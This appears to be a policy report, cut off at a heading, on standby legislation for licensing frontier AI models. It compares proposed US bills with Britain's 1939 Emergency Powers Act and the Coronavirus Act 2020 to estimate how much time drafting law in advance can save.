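# Standby legislation for licensing frontier AI

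## What standby legislation is and which delay it can shorten

Standby legislation is law that a government prepares before needing it. It may be a finished draft or an enacted statute that lies unused until some event makes it necessary. Governments have prepared such law for wars, epidemics and fuel shortages. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because some researchers and legislators want developers to obtain official permission before they build or release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day.

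Standby legislation is an attempt to do part of the work of setting up such a licensing system before a government decides to introduce one. Without it, the government would first need the legal power to require licenses, which usually means passing a bill and getting it signed. It would then need a working office, with a budget, staff able to test a model, and rules on who must apply and with what evidence, and that office would have to make its first round of decisions. Developers would keep training and releasing models in the meantime, unless the government also ordered a pause.

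### What counts as a license

In this report, a license is official permission required to develop, deploy or export a model. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), which governs how federal agencies act, defines the term broadly to include an agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". A bill's wording therefore doesn't reliably show whether it would require a license for AI. The National AI Charter Act, a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026, is plainly a licensing scheme, although it uses the word "charter". AI companies would need a charter to operate, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The FRONTIER Act,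 a House bill of July 2026, would license auditors instead. Under the bill, developers would publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the government of critical safety incidents, and a federal official would license the independent bodies that verify their work, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

Reporting gives a government information, and auditing gives it an outside judgment on whether a developer follows the rules, but neither requires the developer to wait for approval. An emergency order, which temporarily suspends or restricts a named model or developer, can stop a release, but only if the government acts. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines federal standards, examinations, reporting and an emergency order, but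 doesn't include licensing. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court for an extension. If officials are slow, a model stays in use under this scheme but stays off the market under a licensing scheme.

Compulsory testing before release is close to licensing, but it amounts to a license only if the government may refuse the release because of the result. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act that would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (Biometric Update). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined another proposal, which included a mandatory pre-release evaluation by the Center for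 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. CAISI could not block deployment under that proposal, and developers could release their models if it had not finished by a deadline.

### The 2023 proposal

In the spring of 2023, witnesses discussed licensing frontier models before a Senate subcommittee, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, called for "a licensing regime". Later that year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea in more detail. The white paper listed 24 contributors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not imply agreement with every claim. It proposed processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what developers were doing, and ways to make developers comply, of which licensing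 was the strictest. It argued that fines and sanctions come after a breach, whereas a license works beforehand, as it does in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

The paper separated a license to deploy a model widely, which resembles the approval of a drug for sale, from a license to develop one. The case for adding a development license was that thieves can steal a model before its release, that internal use and small trials blur the boundary between development and deployment, and that a company may never intend to release some models. Development licenses also have precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government.

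Anderljung and colleagues did not want licensing straight away. They thought it justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they feared that licensing the systems of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the danger. Licensing is a natural candidate for advance preparation because a government may want it later, if models become dangerous enough. But the same paper also gives a good reason to distrust early drafting. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulatory use, that methods for testing dangerous capabilities were immature, and that premature rules could become hard to change. A bill written in 2023 would have had to settle on a definition anyway or leave it blank.

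Legislatures have mostly chosen milder measures than licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, as seen in state measures such as California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Jayapal's charter plan returns to licensing, but it is still an outline without bill text and does not define "AI company".

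### Why licensing normally needs a statute

In the United States, an agency cannot require AI developers to get a license unless a statute authorizes it to. The Administrative Procedure Act counts requiring a license as a "sanction", along with fines and seizures, and section 558 of the Act forbids an agency to impose a sanction except "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law".

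In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined whether existing laws, from export controls to the law on nuclear secrets, could support a full regime for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and dissemination of frontier models. They concluded that existing powers might achieve some of the regime's goals, but that a robust version "would almost certainly require new legislation". They added that, in the vast majority of cases, the executive should not create such a significant program alone.

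In 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and on July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a progressive policy institute, saw this as a formal practice of government approval for public releases. ARI likewise writes that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. A government can therefore get something like licensing without a statute and with hardly any delay, as long as developers cooperate. But this arrangement lacks a published standard that an applicant could meet and a clear legal basis for refusing a developer who declines to wait.

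### Three forms of prepared law

A shelf bill is a complete draft law kept ready for introduction. The closest recent example from industry is the draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shared with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, so it does not provide for a license.

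A law with a trigger is passed in advance but takes effect only after a certain event, finding or date. In Britain, Parliament can let ministers "turn on" all or part of an Act by a commencement order long after Royal Assent, according to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*.

A dormant power is an authority already in force that the government has not used, or has not yet used for the purpose in question. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the government seize or shut down electronic devices in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought this power might extend to computers and servers, but considered its use for AI unlikely. In June 2026, the American government used an existing power for a new purpose when it issued an export-control order on two Claude models.

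The forms differ politically in when legislators commit themselves. A shelf bill leaves the choice to those in office when the crisis comes. With a trigger, legislators choose in advance, for circumstances they can describe only in general terms. With a dormant power, legislators chose long ago, usually with something else in mind, so an affected company has grounds to challenge its use in court. Bullock and colleagues expected serious legal challenges to some of the uses they surveyed. They also found that some powers were "shovel-ready", while others would need new regulations first.

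### Enabling acts, delegated rules and sunset clauses

A licensing statute rarely contains the whole regime. Legislatures commonly pass an enabling act, also called a parent act. The Open University's *Enabling legislation* explains that such an act sets out the aim and gives a minister or public body the power to work out the details later. Those details are delegated rules, known as agency rules or regulations in the United States and secondary legislation in Britain. The Institute for Government notes that the parent act determines what secondary legislation can do, who can make it and usually by what procedure.

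In Britain, the formal part can be quick. About three quarters of secondary legislation normally becomes law when a minister signs it and stays in force unless either House annuls it, usually within 40 days. Both Houses must approve most of the rest before it becomes law. For emergencies, a parent act can allow a "made affirmative" procedure, in which the rules take effect at once but lapse unless Parliament approves them, usually within 28 or 40 days. Ministers used this procedure for the coronavirus lockdown regulations. Parliament can seldom amend secondary legislation, and the Commons last refused to approve a piece of it in 1978.

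Deciding what the rules should contain is the slow part. The Institute for Security and Technology cites the American law of 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after it passed, officials had still not settled which incidents count as "critical" for reporting. The easiest standby bill to keep ready is what the Hansard Society's *Delegated legislation* calls a skeleton bill, one that consists entirely of delegated powers, because it has no technical thresholds to go out of date. But it leaves the government to decide what the rules should contain after enactment, when it is in a hurry. ARI proposes a compromise for its own scheme. The statute would cover developers who train a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training, and the regulator would review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle.

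A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The UK Parliament's *Sunset clause* gives the usual reason, which is to let Parliament decide again on the law's merits after a fixed period. ARI's whole scheme would expire nine years after enactment. Such a clause can make a broad power easier to vote for, but the drafter of a standby law has to choose whether the period starts at enactment, in which case the law may expire before its trigger occurs, or at activation, in which case an unused power can remain law indefinitely.

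### Statutory and operational lead time

The wait for a licensing regime has two parts. Statutory lead time runs from the decision to act until the legal authority exists. It covers settling the policy, drafting the text, clearing it within government, introducing it, taking it through committees and votes, and getting it signed. Operational lead time runs from then until the regime works, and covers the detailed rules, funding, staff, testing methods and first licensing decisions. The form of preparation determines which steps remain on the day of the decision to act.

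| Step | Shelf bill | Law with a trigger | Dormant power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the statute | over | over | over |
| Passing the statute | still ahead | over | over |
| Detailed rules | still ahead | still ahead, unless officials wrote them while waiting | sometimes in place |
| Money and staff | still ahead | still ahead, unless the government paid for them early | an agency exists, perhaps without AI expertise |
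| First decisions on models | still ahead | still ahead | still ahead |

Preparing legal text in advance directly shortens only statutory lead time, and a shelf bill removes only the drafting part of that. Recent American bills suggest that drafting may be the smaller part. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, an emergency-order bill, on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach by one of its AI agents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in committee on November 26, 126 days after its introduction. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House received that bill on the same July day and referred it to two committees. By December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), one of its two lead authors was rewriting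 it and might go ahead without the other. These bills show that a finished text can sit in committee for months and that its own authors may reopen it, but they are members' bills in an ordinary session, so they are weak evidence of how fast a determined majority could move. Even a determined majority in Congress is not always enough. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), judge the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain after midterm elections that left different parties in control of Congress and the White House.

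A well-drafted bill can indirectly shorten the operational delay. It can authorise money and faster hiring, and it can set deadlines, as the Kill Switch Act does by requiring rules within 90 days of enactment. But a deadline does not supply people who can evaluate a frontier model. ARI proposes that government examiners do all the work at first because there is no healthy market of independent verifiers, and the Institute for Security and Technology concludes that a pre-release test is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows.

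A licensing statute may take effect before the agency is ready to decide applications, so drafters must choose when developers first need a license. If they need one from the day the statute takes effect, nobody can lawfully release a covered model until the agency is ready, and the law works as a pause. If the duty begins only once the agency is ready, developers can release models without a license in the meantime. Provisional licenses or an emergency power for the interval would ease this problem, but the drafters have to include them in the statute. Any estimate of the time that preparation saves has to count this interval as well as the time spent in the legislature.

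Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as wartime regulations and AI bills. What was ready when the government decided to act: an outline, a full text, a law in force, or an office with staff? What prompted the government to act? How many days passed between the decision and the legal authority, and how many more before the regime was working? What was still missing once the law was in force? The third question counts from the decision rather than from the event that prompted it, because having a draft ready cannot stop a government from hesitating.

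## Britain's wartime powers: regulations drafted in peace and enacted in a day

On August 24, 1939, ten days before Britain declared war on Germany, Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day. The Act let the government make regulations on almost anything to do with the war, including the seizure of property and detention without trial. Officials had been working on the bill and the regulations for years. It is the clearest example of a shelf bill that worked, since ministers already had a finished text and brought it into force two days later.

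### Fifteen years of drafting

The drafting began because of problems in the previous war. In August 1914 the Home Secretary came to the Commons with no draft bill and half a sheet of notes, as a later Home Secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, recalled in Hansard (1939), the official record of parliamentary debates. The Commons gave him the powers anyway. According to ibiblio's *Organisation at the Centre*, a chapter of the official history of the British war economy, the government at first meant to interfere as little as possible, but when it had to interfere drastically, people took it to court and often won. Hoare recalled that about half a dozen separate Defence of the Realm bills between 1914 and 1918 had left the law ragged and confused.

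In 1924, officials began to study the powers Britain would need in another war. They worked under the Committee of Imperial Defence, an advisory body of ministers and experts under the Prime Minister. *Detention without Trial in the Second World War* (Simpson, 1988) describes how a committee of civil servants produced a draft bill and a draft regulation on detention in 1937. By July of that year, the Committee of Imperial Defence had approved the bill and a comprehensive code of regulations, and had listed the subjects that would need separate Acts.

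A War Emergency Legislation Sub-Committee handled the draft regulations. Between 1937 and 1939 officials filled in missing detail, kept the text up to date and drafted further emergency bills to go with it. At least one of the departments that would have to apply the regulations, the Ministry of Labour, also received a copy. The National Archives' *Committee of Imperial Defence, War Emergency Legislation Sub-Committee* lists a 1939 set among the ministry's private office papers.

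Much of this work went on while the government declined to plan for any particular war. Under the Cabinet's "ten-year rule", which lasted from 1919 to 1932, planners had to assume that no great war would come for ten years. According to ibiblio's *Between the Wars*, an earlier chapter of the same history, the officers responsible for military supply asked in 1928 whether they should plan for mountains or plains and for a hot or a cold climate. The Committee of Imperial Defence couldn't answer. A supply plan is of little use without such facts, but drafters didn't need them to write a bill that let ministers make whatever regulations seemed necessary. That is probably one reason the legal preparations of 1939 were so far ahead of the industrial ones.

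The drafts were part of a larger plan called the War Book. The National Archives describes it as a comprehensive list of what each department had to do if war became imminent, and dates the committee that prepared it to 1911. The National Archives' *Committee of Imperial Defence* lists a 1937 edition in a file that runs to 1939. Planners divided the approach of war into stages, beginning with a "precautionary stage" before the fighting. According to The National Archives, in Cold War editions some measures took effect automatically at that stage while others needed a separate Cabinet decision, and each department kept its own war book.

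### Choosing the moment

The draft bill was well advanced two years before the war, but the government held it back while Germany annexed Austria, won the Sudetenland at Munich and marched into Prague. Officials argued over whether to introduce it before an emergency, at the start of one, or only once fighting had begun. The official history on ibiblio treats this as a practical question that depended on how the crisis unfolded. Simpson, who worked from Home Office and Cabinet papers, found that the planners also feared Parliament might defeat the scheme if it had time to consider the implications, so they thought it best to wait for a crisis. If he is right, the bill passed quickly in August 1939 partly because the government had avoided a debate it might have lost.

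In April 1939 the Cabinet decided to pass the bill at the beginning of an emergency, when precautions such as moving civilians out of the cities would already be under way. It also agreed to divide the regulations into Code A, which could be issued before war broke out, and Code B, which was for afterwards and contained the more severe restrictions on civil liberties, such as detention without trial. The division also let ministers ask Parliament for one very wide Act while promising that the harshest regulations would wait.

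### August 24, 1939

On August 22, the day Berlin and Moscow announced that they were close to a non-aggression pact, the Cabinet decided to introduce the bill. Parliament, recalled from its summer recess, met two days later at a quarter to three. The Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, moved a procedure motion, recorded in Hansard, that allowed a minister to present the bill without notice, let the Commons take every stage on the same day, and treated the usual rules on public spending as satisfied. Members could collect printed copies of the bill at once, but they spent the afternoon debating the international situation.

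Hoare opened the debate on the bill itself at 6.45 p.m. The Commons passed it without amendment shortly after 9.28 p.m. The Lords passed it and the King gave his assent the same day.

Nobody forced a vote on the principle of the bill, but members had many objections. Edmund Harvey thought the power to suspend or modify any Act of Parliament was needlessly wide, and wanted a judicial authority to look at each case of detention. The Liberals would have preferred regulations to lapse unless the Commons approved them. Hoare had considered this and refused because a war might produce hundreds of regulations a year, so the Commons kept only the power to annul regulations within 28 days. The bill had been prepared over years, but its wording was still open to question. Kingsley Griffith, another Liberal, noticed that the first clause joined its list of purposes with "and", so a regulation might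 have to serve all of them together. Hoare passed on the government draftsman's reply that "and" sometimes means "or".

The unions worried more about strikes. Hoare had met the Trades Union Congress the day before, and he assured the Commons that the government would not use the regulations to deal with industrial disputes, wages or hours. Any changes there would come in separate legislation. The bill itself ruled out industrial conscription, or directing people into particular jobs. Hoare also promised not to issue regulations on internment or press censorship until the country was involved in hostilities. Sir Richard Acland asked for the promise about the press to be written into the bill, but it was not.

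The longest argument was about the bill's duration. The version that ministers first showed to the party leaders had no time limit, and the leaders obtained a limit of 12 months, renewable by resolutions of both Houses. Geoffrey Mander wanted a limit of two months, or until the end of any war that began in that time, so that Parliament could examine the bill properly if peace held. In the debate on his amendment, recorded in Hansard, another member correctly guessed that the government had had the bill "in their pigeon-hole for some time", and said that a quiet period was the right time to discuss it. Hoare refused the amendment.

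### A short Act and long regulations

The Act was short because it was purely an enabling act. UK Parliament's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939* (1939) let the government make such regulations as appeared "necessary or expedient" for purposes that included public safety, defence and the conduct of any war. Those regulations could authorize other people to make orders, which could lead to directions and general licenses. A wartime license to trade or manufacture might therefore be three steps removed from anything Parliament had voted on.

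Hoare explained that no minister could say in advance which powers a war would require. The arrangement was also convenient, because Parliament could pass a short bill in an evening and ministers could change regulations without another Act. The King made the first regulations at a Privy Council on the Friday, the day after the Act passed. *Safety of the Realm* (1939), a press report of that week, counted 104 of them, in five parts. In the First World War, the government had issued its first consolidated code in November 1914, about three months after the fighting began. The comparison is rough, because ministers in 1914 wanted much less control at first, but it suggests that drafting the regulations in advance saved time. Parliament had also granted the powers quickly in 1914, without a prepared draft, so the time saved in 1939 came mainly after the Act, when officials already had the regulations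 written.

Parliament had little chance to scrutinise the regulations, because members voted for the Act before the government published them. The planners had set aside the detention power for a final check by ministers, who never found time for it in August. The safeguards had also weakened. The 1937 scheme gave detainees a right to a lawyer before an advisory committee chaired by a judge or former judge, but by September the scheme guaranteed neither a lawyer nor a judge.

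Officials observed one limit on their preparations. In May 1939 the security service, MI5, asked the Home Office for detention orders signed in advance. The head of the Home Office refused because the power to make them did not yet exist.

### The fight over Regulation 18B

The government made the second batch of regulations on September 1, including Regulation 18B, which let the Home Secretary detain anyone if he was satisfied that this was necessary to prevent acts harmful to public safety or defence. Britain was not at war until September 3, so if Simpson's dates are right, the government broke Hoare's undertaking by two days.

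The Commons debated the regulations on October 31, and members of all parties attacked 18B. They could reject the whole second batch but not amend it, which gave them some leverage because the government would have lost every regulation in the batch if defeated. Ministers avoided a vote by promising to consult. A Cabinet committee paper dated November 9, listed in The National Archives' *Defence Regulations*, records the Home Secretary's discussion with members of the political parties, and a new 18B followed on November 23. The Home Secretary now needed reasonable cause to believe that a person was of hostile origin or associations, or had recently been involved in harmful acts. Detainees could object to an advisory committee, whose chairman had to tell them the grounds for their detention, as a minister explained in Hansard (1941). The government softened other regulations in the same round,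 including one on spreading disaffection among people in the King's service, according to Papers Past's *Defence of Realm*, a news report from the end of November.

Correcting the regulation therefore took 12 weeks, whereas Parliament passed the Act that authorized it in one evening. The government made only 26 detention orders before the change, so the delay did limited harm. But the new wording did not prevent the large-scale detentions of the following summer. Simpson, in *Rhetoric, Reality, and Regulation 18B*, counts 1,847 orders in all and 1,428 people in custody at the end of August 1940. The courts interpreted "reasonable cause" as a matter for the Home Secretary's judgment and released one detainee, whom the police rearrested within a fortnight.

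Members of Parliament had little hope of following the rest of the orders. In June 1940 ministers laid a set of amending orders before the Commons six days after making them (Hansard, 1940). The government's draftsmen had to reissue the general regulations in new volumes as they changed (Hansard, *Statutory Rules and Orders*). When a member complained in 1943 that the House had debated only a handful of the orders, Clement Attlee, the Labour leader and by then a senior minister, replied that Parliament would not get on with the war if it discussed every detail (Hansard, 1943). The Commons set up a select committee to examine the orders in 1944, nearly five years after the Act.

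### May 1940, and Australia's copy

On May 22, 1940, with the battle in France going badly, the government asked Parliament for more powers. Attlee moved a procedure motion in exactly the same form as the previous August's (Hansard, 1940), and members received the bill that afternoon. James Maxton said that at first glance he couldn't see what it added. The government already had full powers over property, but the bill added power over people's labor, which the 1939 Act had ruled out. Parliament passed the bill that day, removing the limit that the unions had obtained nine months earlier.

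Another Emergency Powers Act of 1940, which set up special courts for areas under enemy attack, was much harder to pass. The Commons debated it for three days and the Lords for two. It was also a short bill, introduced during the same national crisis, but members were much less willing to give up the ordinary criminal courts than to give up control over property and work. The government never needed to use the Act.

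Australia adapted the British drafts and brought them into force by a different legal route. Its Defence Minister told Parliament on September 7, 1939, in a statement printed in Historic Hansard, that officials had held draft war legislation ready in Canberra. On August 24 the government accepted a recommendation to bring it into use. Australian Cabinet's *Cabinet Minute* (1939) records that ministers also agreed to tell heads of department privately to proceed, under Australia's own War Book, as if a state of international tension existed. The next day the Federal Executive Council used the existing Defence Act to make regulations on general security, aliens, passports and the transfer of ships and aircraft. Parliament did not have to pass a bill first. With rules already drafted and a power already in force, Australia moved as fast as Britain. The member who replied to the minister asked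 for regular statements and time to debate them.

### What the Act left undone

Hoare had hoped that a single Act would be enough, but in the opening weeks of the war the government asked Parliament for some sixty more. The Defence Act did not cover taxation or general public spending, and ministers judged it wiser to let Parliament fully debate subjects such as military conscription and compensation for property.

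The War Book also provided for new ministries, and preparation for these went well beyond drafting. A small food department had been planning for war before it became independent in the spring of 1939, and the Ministry of Supply was set up that summer. On September 1 Parliament passed a bill allowing the government to create further ministries, and ministers for home security, economic warfare, information, food and shipping took office soon afterwards. But the civil service had too few people and too little expert knowledge to staff the economic ministries, so these ministries recruited academics from a national register and built up their industrial controls mainly with businessmen from the industries concerned. Regulation 55 gave the government comprehensive control over industry when its industrial plans were still elementary.

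The powers also lasted longer than the emergency. Hoare had told the Commons that the government did not intend to use them for peacetime purposes. A draft bill, History Commons' *Emergency Laws (Transitional Provisions)* (1945), would have continued some of the regulations for a limited period after the Emergency Powers Acts expired and made parts of others permanent.

### How far the example carries over to AI

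Parliament moved in a day because nearly all its members accepted the danger. Even a small group that opposed the government's whole policy on the war chose not to force a vote on the bill. Parliament also passed a coronavirus law very quickly in 2020, during another general emergency. The slow progress of the AI Kill Switch Act suggests that Congress has no such agreement about AI. A British government also normally has a majority in the Commons, while an American president may face a hostile Congress. And British courts could not strike down the 1939 Act or overrule ministers' judgment of what was "necessary or expedient". An American licensing agency with powers that broad would probably be sued by the first developer it refused.

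Staffing is the other weak point in the comparison. Britain built its wartime controls on established departments, and the Committee of Imperial Defence's sub-committees alone had involved nearly 900 people in 1938. Even so, the new ministries had to borrow experts from the industries they controlled. An AI licensing office would start with far fewer people. It would probably have to hire from the leading developers, so some of its examiners would be judging their former employers' models.

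## The Coronavirus Act 2020 and the influenza bill drafted before it

When Covid-19 began to spread in January 2020, the British government already had a draft emergency bill for an influenza pandemic. Officials turned it into the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in six days in March, nearly as fast as the one-day Act of 1939. The next day, ministers put the most drastic restrictions, England's first lockdown rules, into law under a different statute. They used a dormant power added in 2008 to the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984.

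### From Exercise Cygnus to a draft bill

The influenza bill grew out of Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from the health department, 12 other departments, the health service, local services, prisons and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They acted out the seventh week of an imaginary flu pandemic that could affect half the population and, if the government did nothing to reduce the harm, cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise tested whether public services could cope once the disease had spread widely. According to the UK government's *UK pandemic preparedness* (2020), it was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways of preventing widespread transmission.

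One of its four main conclusions was that the government should consider "legislative easements", temporary relaxations of legal duties that would let hospitals, councils and registrars keep working with too few staff. In February 2017 a subcommittee of the National Security Council commissioned a follow-up program. The health department and the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit then worked with the devolved governments to draft a Pandemic Influenza Bill.

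Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal interrupted the wider program. A government tracker published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) shows that planners paused work on an overall plan for running the pandemic response. The tracker lists eight of the 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. But the health department worked on the bill in 2019 and had a draft in January 2020, according to its most senior civil servant, Wormald (2023), in *Sixth Witness Statement of Sir Christopher Stephen Wormald*.

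That draft was well advanced but not ready to print. The January 21 version, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published as *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020), had 22 clauses and seven schedules, including clauses on when the law would start and expire. The cover still had the placeholder "[Name to be replaced]" for the minister who would vouch for the bill's compatibility with human rights, and the contents list included the drafters' working codes.

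### What the draft covered

Most of the draft's subjects reappear in the Act. The table compares the draft's contents list with the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020*, a guide to the Act's sections. It compares only subjects, so the wording of individual clauses may have changed more than the table suggests.

| Subject | Flu draft, January 2020 | Coronavirus Act |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency registration of health staff | yes | yes |
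| Indemnity for clinical negligence | yes | yes |
| Changes to mental health law | yes | yes |
| Relaxed duties to assess care needs | yes | yes |
| Simpler registration of deaths | yes | yes |
| Closing schools and childcare | yes | yes |
| Early release of prisoners | yes | no |
| Banning gatherings and closing premises | no | yes |
| Testing, isolating and detaining infectious people | no | yes |
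| Information on food supply | no | yes |
| Sick pay from the first day | no | yes |
| Postponing elections | no | yes |
| Protecting tenants from eviction | no | yes, added in the Commons |

The draft therefore supplied most of the administrative relief but almost no powers to control the public. School closure was the one large restriction. This matches the exercise, which began after containment had failed and focused on managing the consequences. The drafters may also have left out lockdown powers because the 1984 Act already provided them in England and Wales. That would explain only part of the gap, because the draft was meant for all four nations, and the public health laws of Scotland and Northern Ireland turned out to be too weak for a full response to Covid.

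### Six days in Parliament and the weeks before

Officials began to rework the flu bill for Covid sometime between January 21, when it still had its old title, and the first days of March. Swinson (2023), the health department official responsible for the Act, gave the inquiry several later dates. On March 2 ministers considered a Cabinet Office paper on whether existing emergency law could replace a new statute. On March 5 advice to the Health Secretary mentioned a forthcoming equality analysis of the whole Coronavirus Bill. On March 15 officials asked him to clear the draft. The reworking thus lasted between two and eight weeks.

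According to the Health Foundation's *Coronavirus Act 2020*, the government introduced the bill on March 19 and it received Royal Assent on March 25. Parliament sat on only four days in that period. Ministers received the promised equality analysis on March 20, when the bill was already before the Commons.

It is harder to say how much time the flu draft saved. Nearly three years passed between the commission in February 2017 and the draft in January 2020, but officials had other work and no pandemic to hurry them, so they would have gone much faster in a crisis. The government's lawyers could also evidently draft quickly from nothing, since they wrote the new parts of the Act, such as those on elections and sick pay, in the same few weeks as they adapted the old ones.

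The greater saving of time was probably in reaching agreement. The UK government says the flu bill made departments think in advance about how a pandemic would affect them and which powers they would need. The government is judging its own preparations, but the draft's contents support the claim. The draft has separate provisions for Northern Ireland on mental health, deaths and pharmacists, and separate indemnity clauses for each legal system. The Act also needed the consent of the devolved legislatures. Settling all this for the first time in March 2020 would have been difficult, so it seems plausible that the draft saved some weeks. Given how quickly everything else went through, it seems implausible that it saved many months.

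An AI licensing bill would raise similar questions among departments about who tests the models, who decides on a license, and who may see classified results. Officials might save more time by settling these questions in advance than by refining the bill's wording.

### Why the lockdown rested on the 1984 Act

The Coronavirus Act contained lockdown powers that ministers never used. Section 52 and Schedule 22 let them ban gatherings and close premises after declaring a serious and imminent threat to public health. These powers had been law for a day when the government made the Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations on March 26. The regulations required people to stay at home unless they had a reasonable excuse, and closed many businesses. Ministers made them under section 45C of the 1984 Act instead.

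Swinson explained that officials generally prefer an existing power where one will do, and that Parliament had designed the 1984 Act for controlling infectious disease. The department meant to keep Schedule 22, the new lockdown power, in reserve for cases outside the older Act's scope, such as some involving critical national infrastructure.

The relevant part of the 1984 Act dates from 2008, when Parliament modernized it after the SARS outbreak. The Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers (2025), a group of mainly legal and public health experts chaired by a former appeal judge, explains how it works. Section 45C lets ministers make regulations to prevent, control or respond to the spread of infection without first declaring an emergency. Before Covid, ministers had last used these powers in 2010, for routine purposes such as requiring doctors to report certain diseases.

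The Act allows a minister to impose a restriction only if they consider it proportionate to its purpose. Regulations may not compel anyone to undergo medical treatment. They cannot impose quarantine or detention directly, but they can let someone order either in response to a serious and imminent threat. Both Houses must normally approve a draft before it becomes law. If a minister declares the matter urgent, however, section 45R allows them to make the regulations first, under the made affirmative procedure, with the vote following within 28 days, not counting recesses of more than four days.

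This urgent procedure made the lockdown quick to enact. The Prime Minister announced it on the evening of March 23, and the regulations followed three days later. Unlike in 1939, officials already had the statute, and they generally drafted regulations after ministers had made each policy decision. Housing ministry officials prepared some of the earliest regulations. Officials then had to keep revising the rules. In May they added visits to public open spaces for mental health to the list of reasonable excuses, and in June they allowed people living alone to form a "support bubble" with another household.

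Some lawyers doubted that the 1984 Act allowed restrictions on an entire population, arguing that the Parliament of 2008 had neither foreseen nor intended them. One of these lawyers, Tom Hickman, later a member of the commission, thought the government should have passed a new statute specifically for social distancing. The Court of Appeal decided in the *Dolan* case that ministers could use the Act for national lockdowns, and the Supreme Court refused permission to appeal. By then ministers had been relying on the power for months because it was the quickest legal route. If the court had ruled against them, a great many of their rules would have been invalid.

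The new Act was still necessary, mostly to help institutions and households live with the restrictions imposed under the old law. It let the Treasury set up the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers who had to stay at home, and it removed obstacles to bringing retired nurses and doctors back. It also gave Scotland and Northern Ireland temporary copies of the section 45C powers, though only for Covid.

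An American government that wanted to license AI models could not divide the work this way, because it has no counterpart to section 45C that plainly covers them. Its shelf bill would have to contain the restrictions as well as the administrative arrangements, and developers would fight the restrictions hardest.

### The Civil Contingencies Act, left unused

Britain also had a general emergency statute, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make temporary regulations for almost any kind of emergency without asking Parliament first. The government must meet strict tests of urgency and necessity. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days if it is sitting, and under section 26 they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

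The March 2 paper to COBR, the government's crisis committee, advised that the Act was "not appropriate in this scenario". As Swinson explained, it is a last resort for when the government cannot get a bill through Parliament in time, and in March 2020 the government believed it could. A statute also gave everyone more legal certainty than regulations that might lapse within a week. The half-finished flu bill probably strengthened the case against using the Act, because it made ordinary legislation faster. A shelf bill for AI would likely make an emergency power harder to justify in the same way, since a court may ask why the government needed the power if the legislature could pass the bill in days.

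The government also argued that a bill let Parliament examine the measures before they became law. That was true of the Coronavirus Act, but not of the lockdown regulations, which took effect before any vote. Parliament would have had to approve the regulations within a week under the Civil Contingencies Act, compared with 28 days or more under the 1984 Act. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, was among those who thought the Civil Contingencies Act was the better basis for the restrictions.

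Moosavian, Walker and Blick went further in *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, describing a state in panic that ignored good laws it already had and rushed through a "shabbily drafted" one "with scant debate". Their complaint is strongest where the Coronavirus Act duplicated powers that ministers already held in England, such as the power to ban gatherings, and weaker for the return of retired health workers or the furlough scheme, which needed new law of some kind. The Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers also criticised the government's methods, but it rejected the 2004 Act as a general tool for health emergencies and preferred to keep the 1984 powers with tighter controls.

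### Powers kept in reserve

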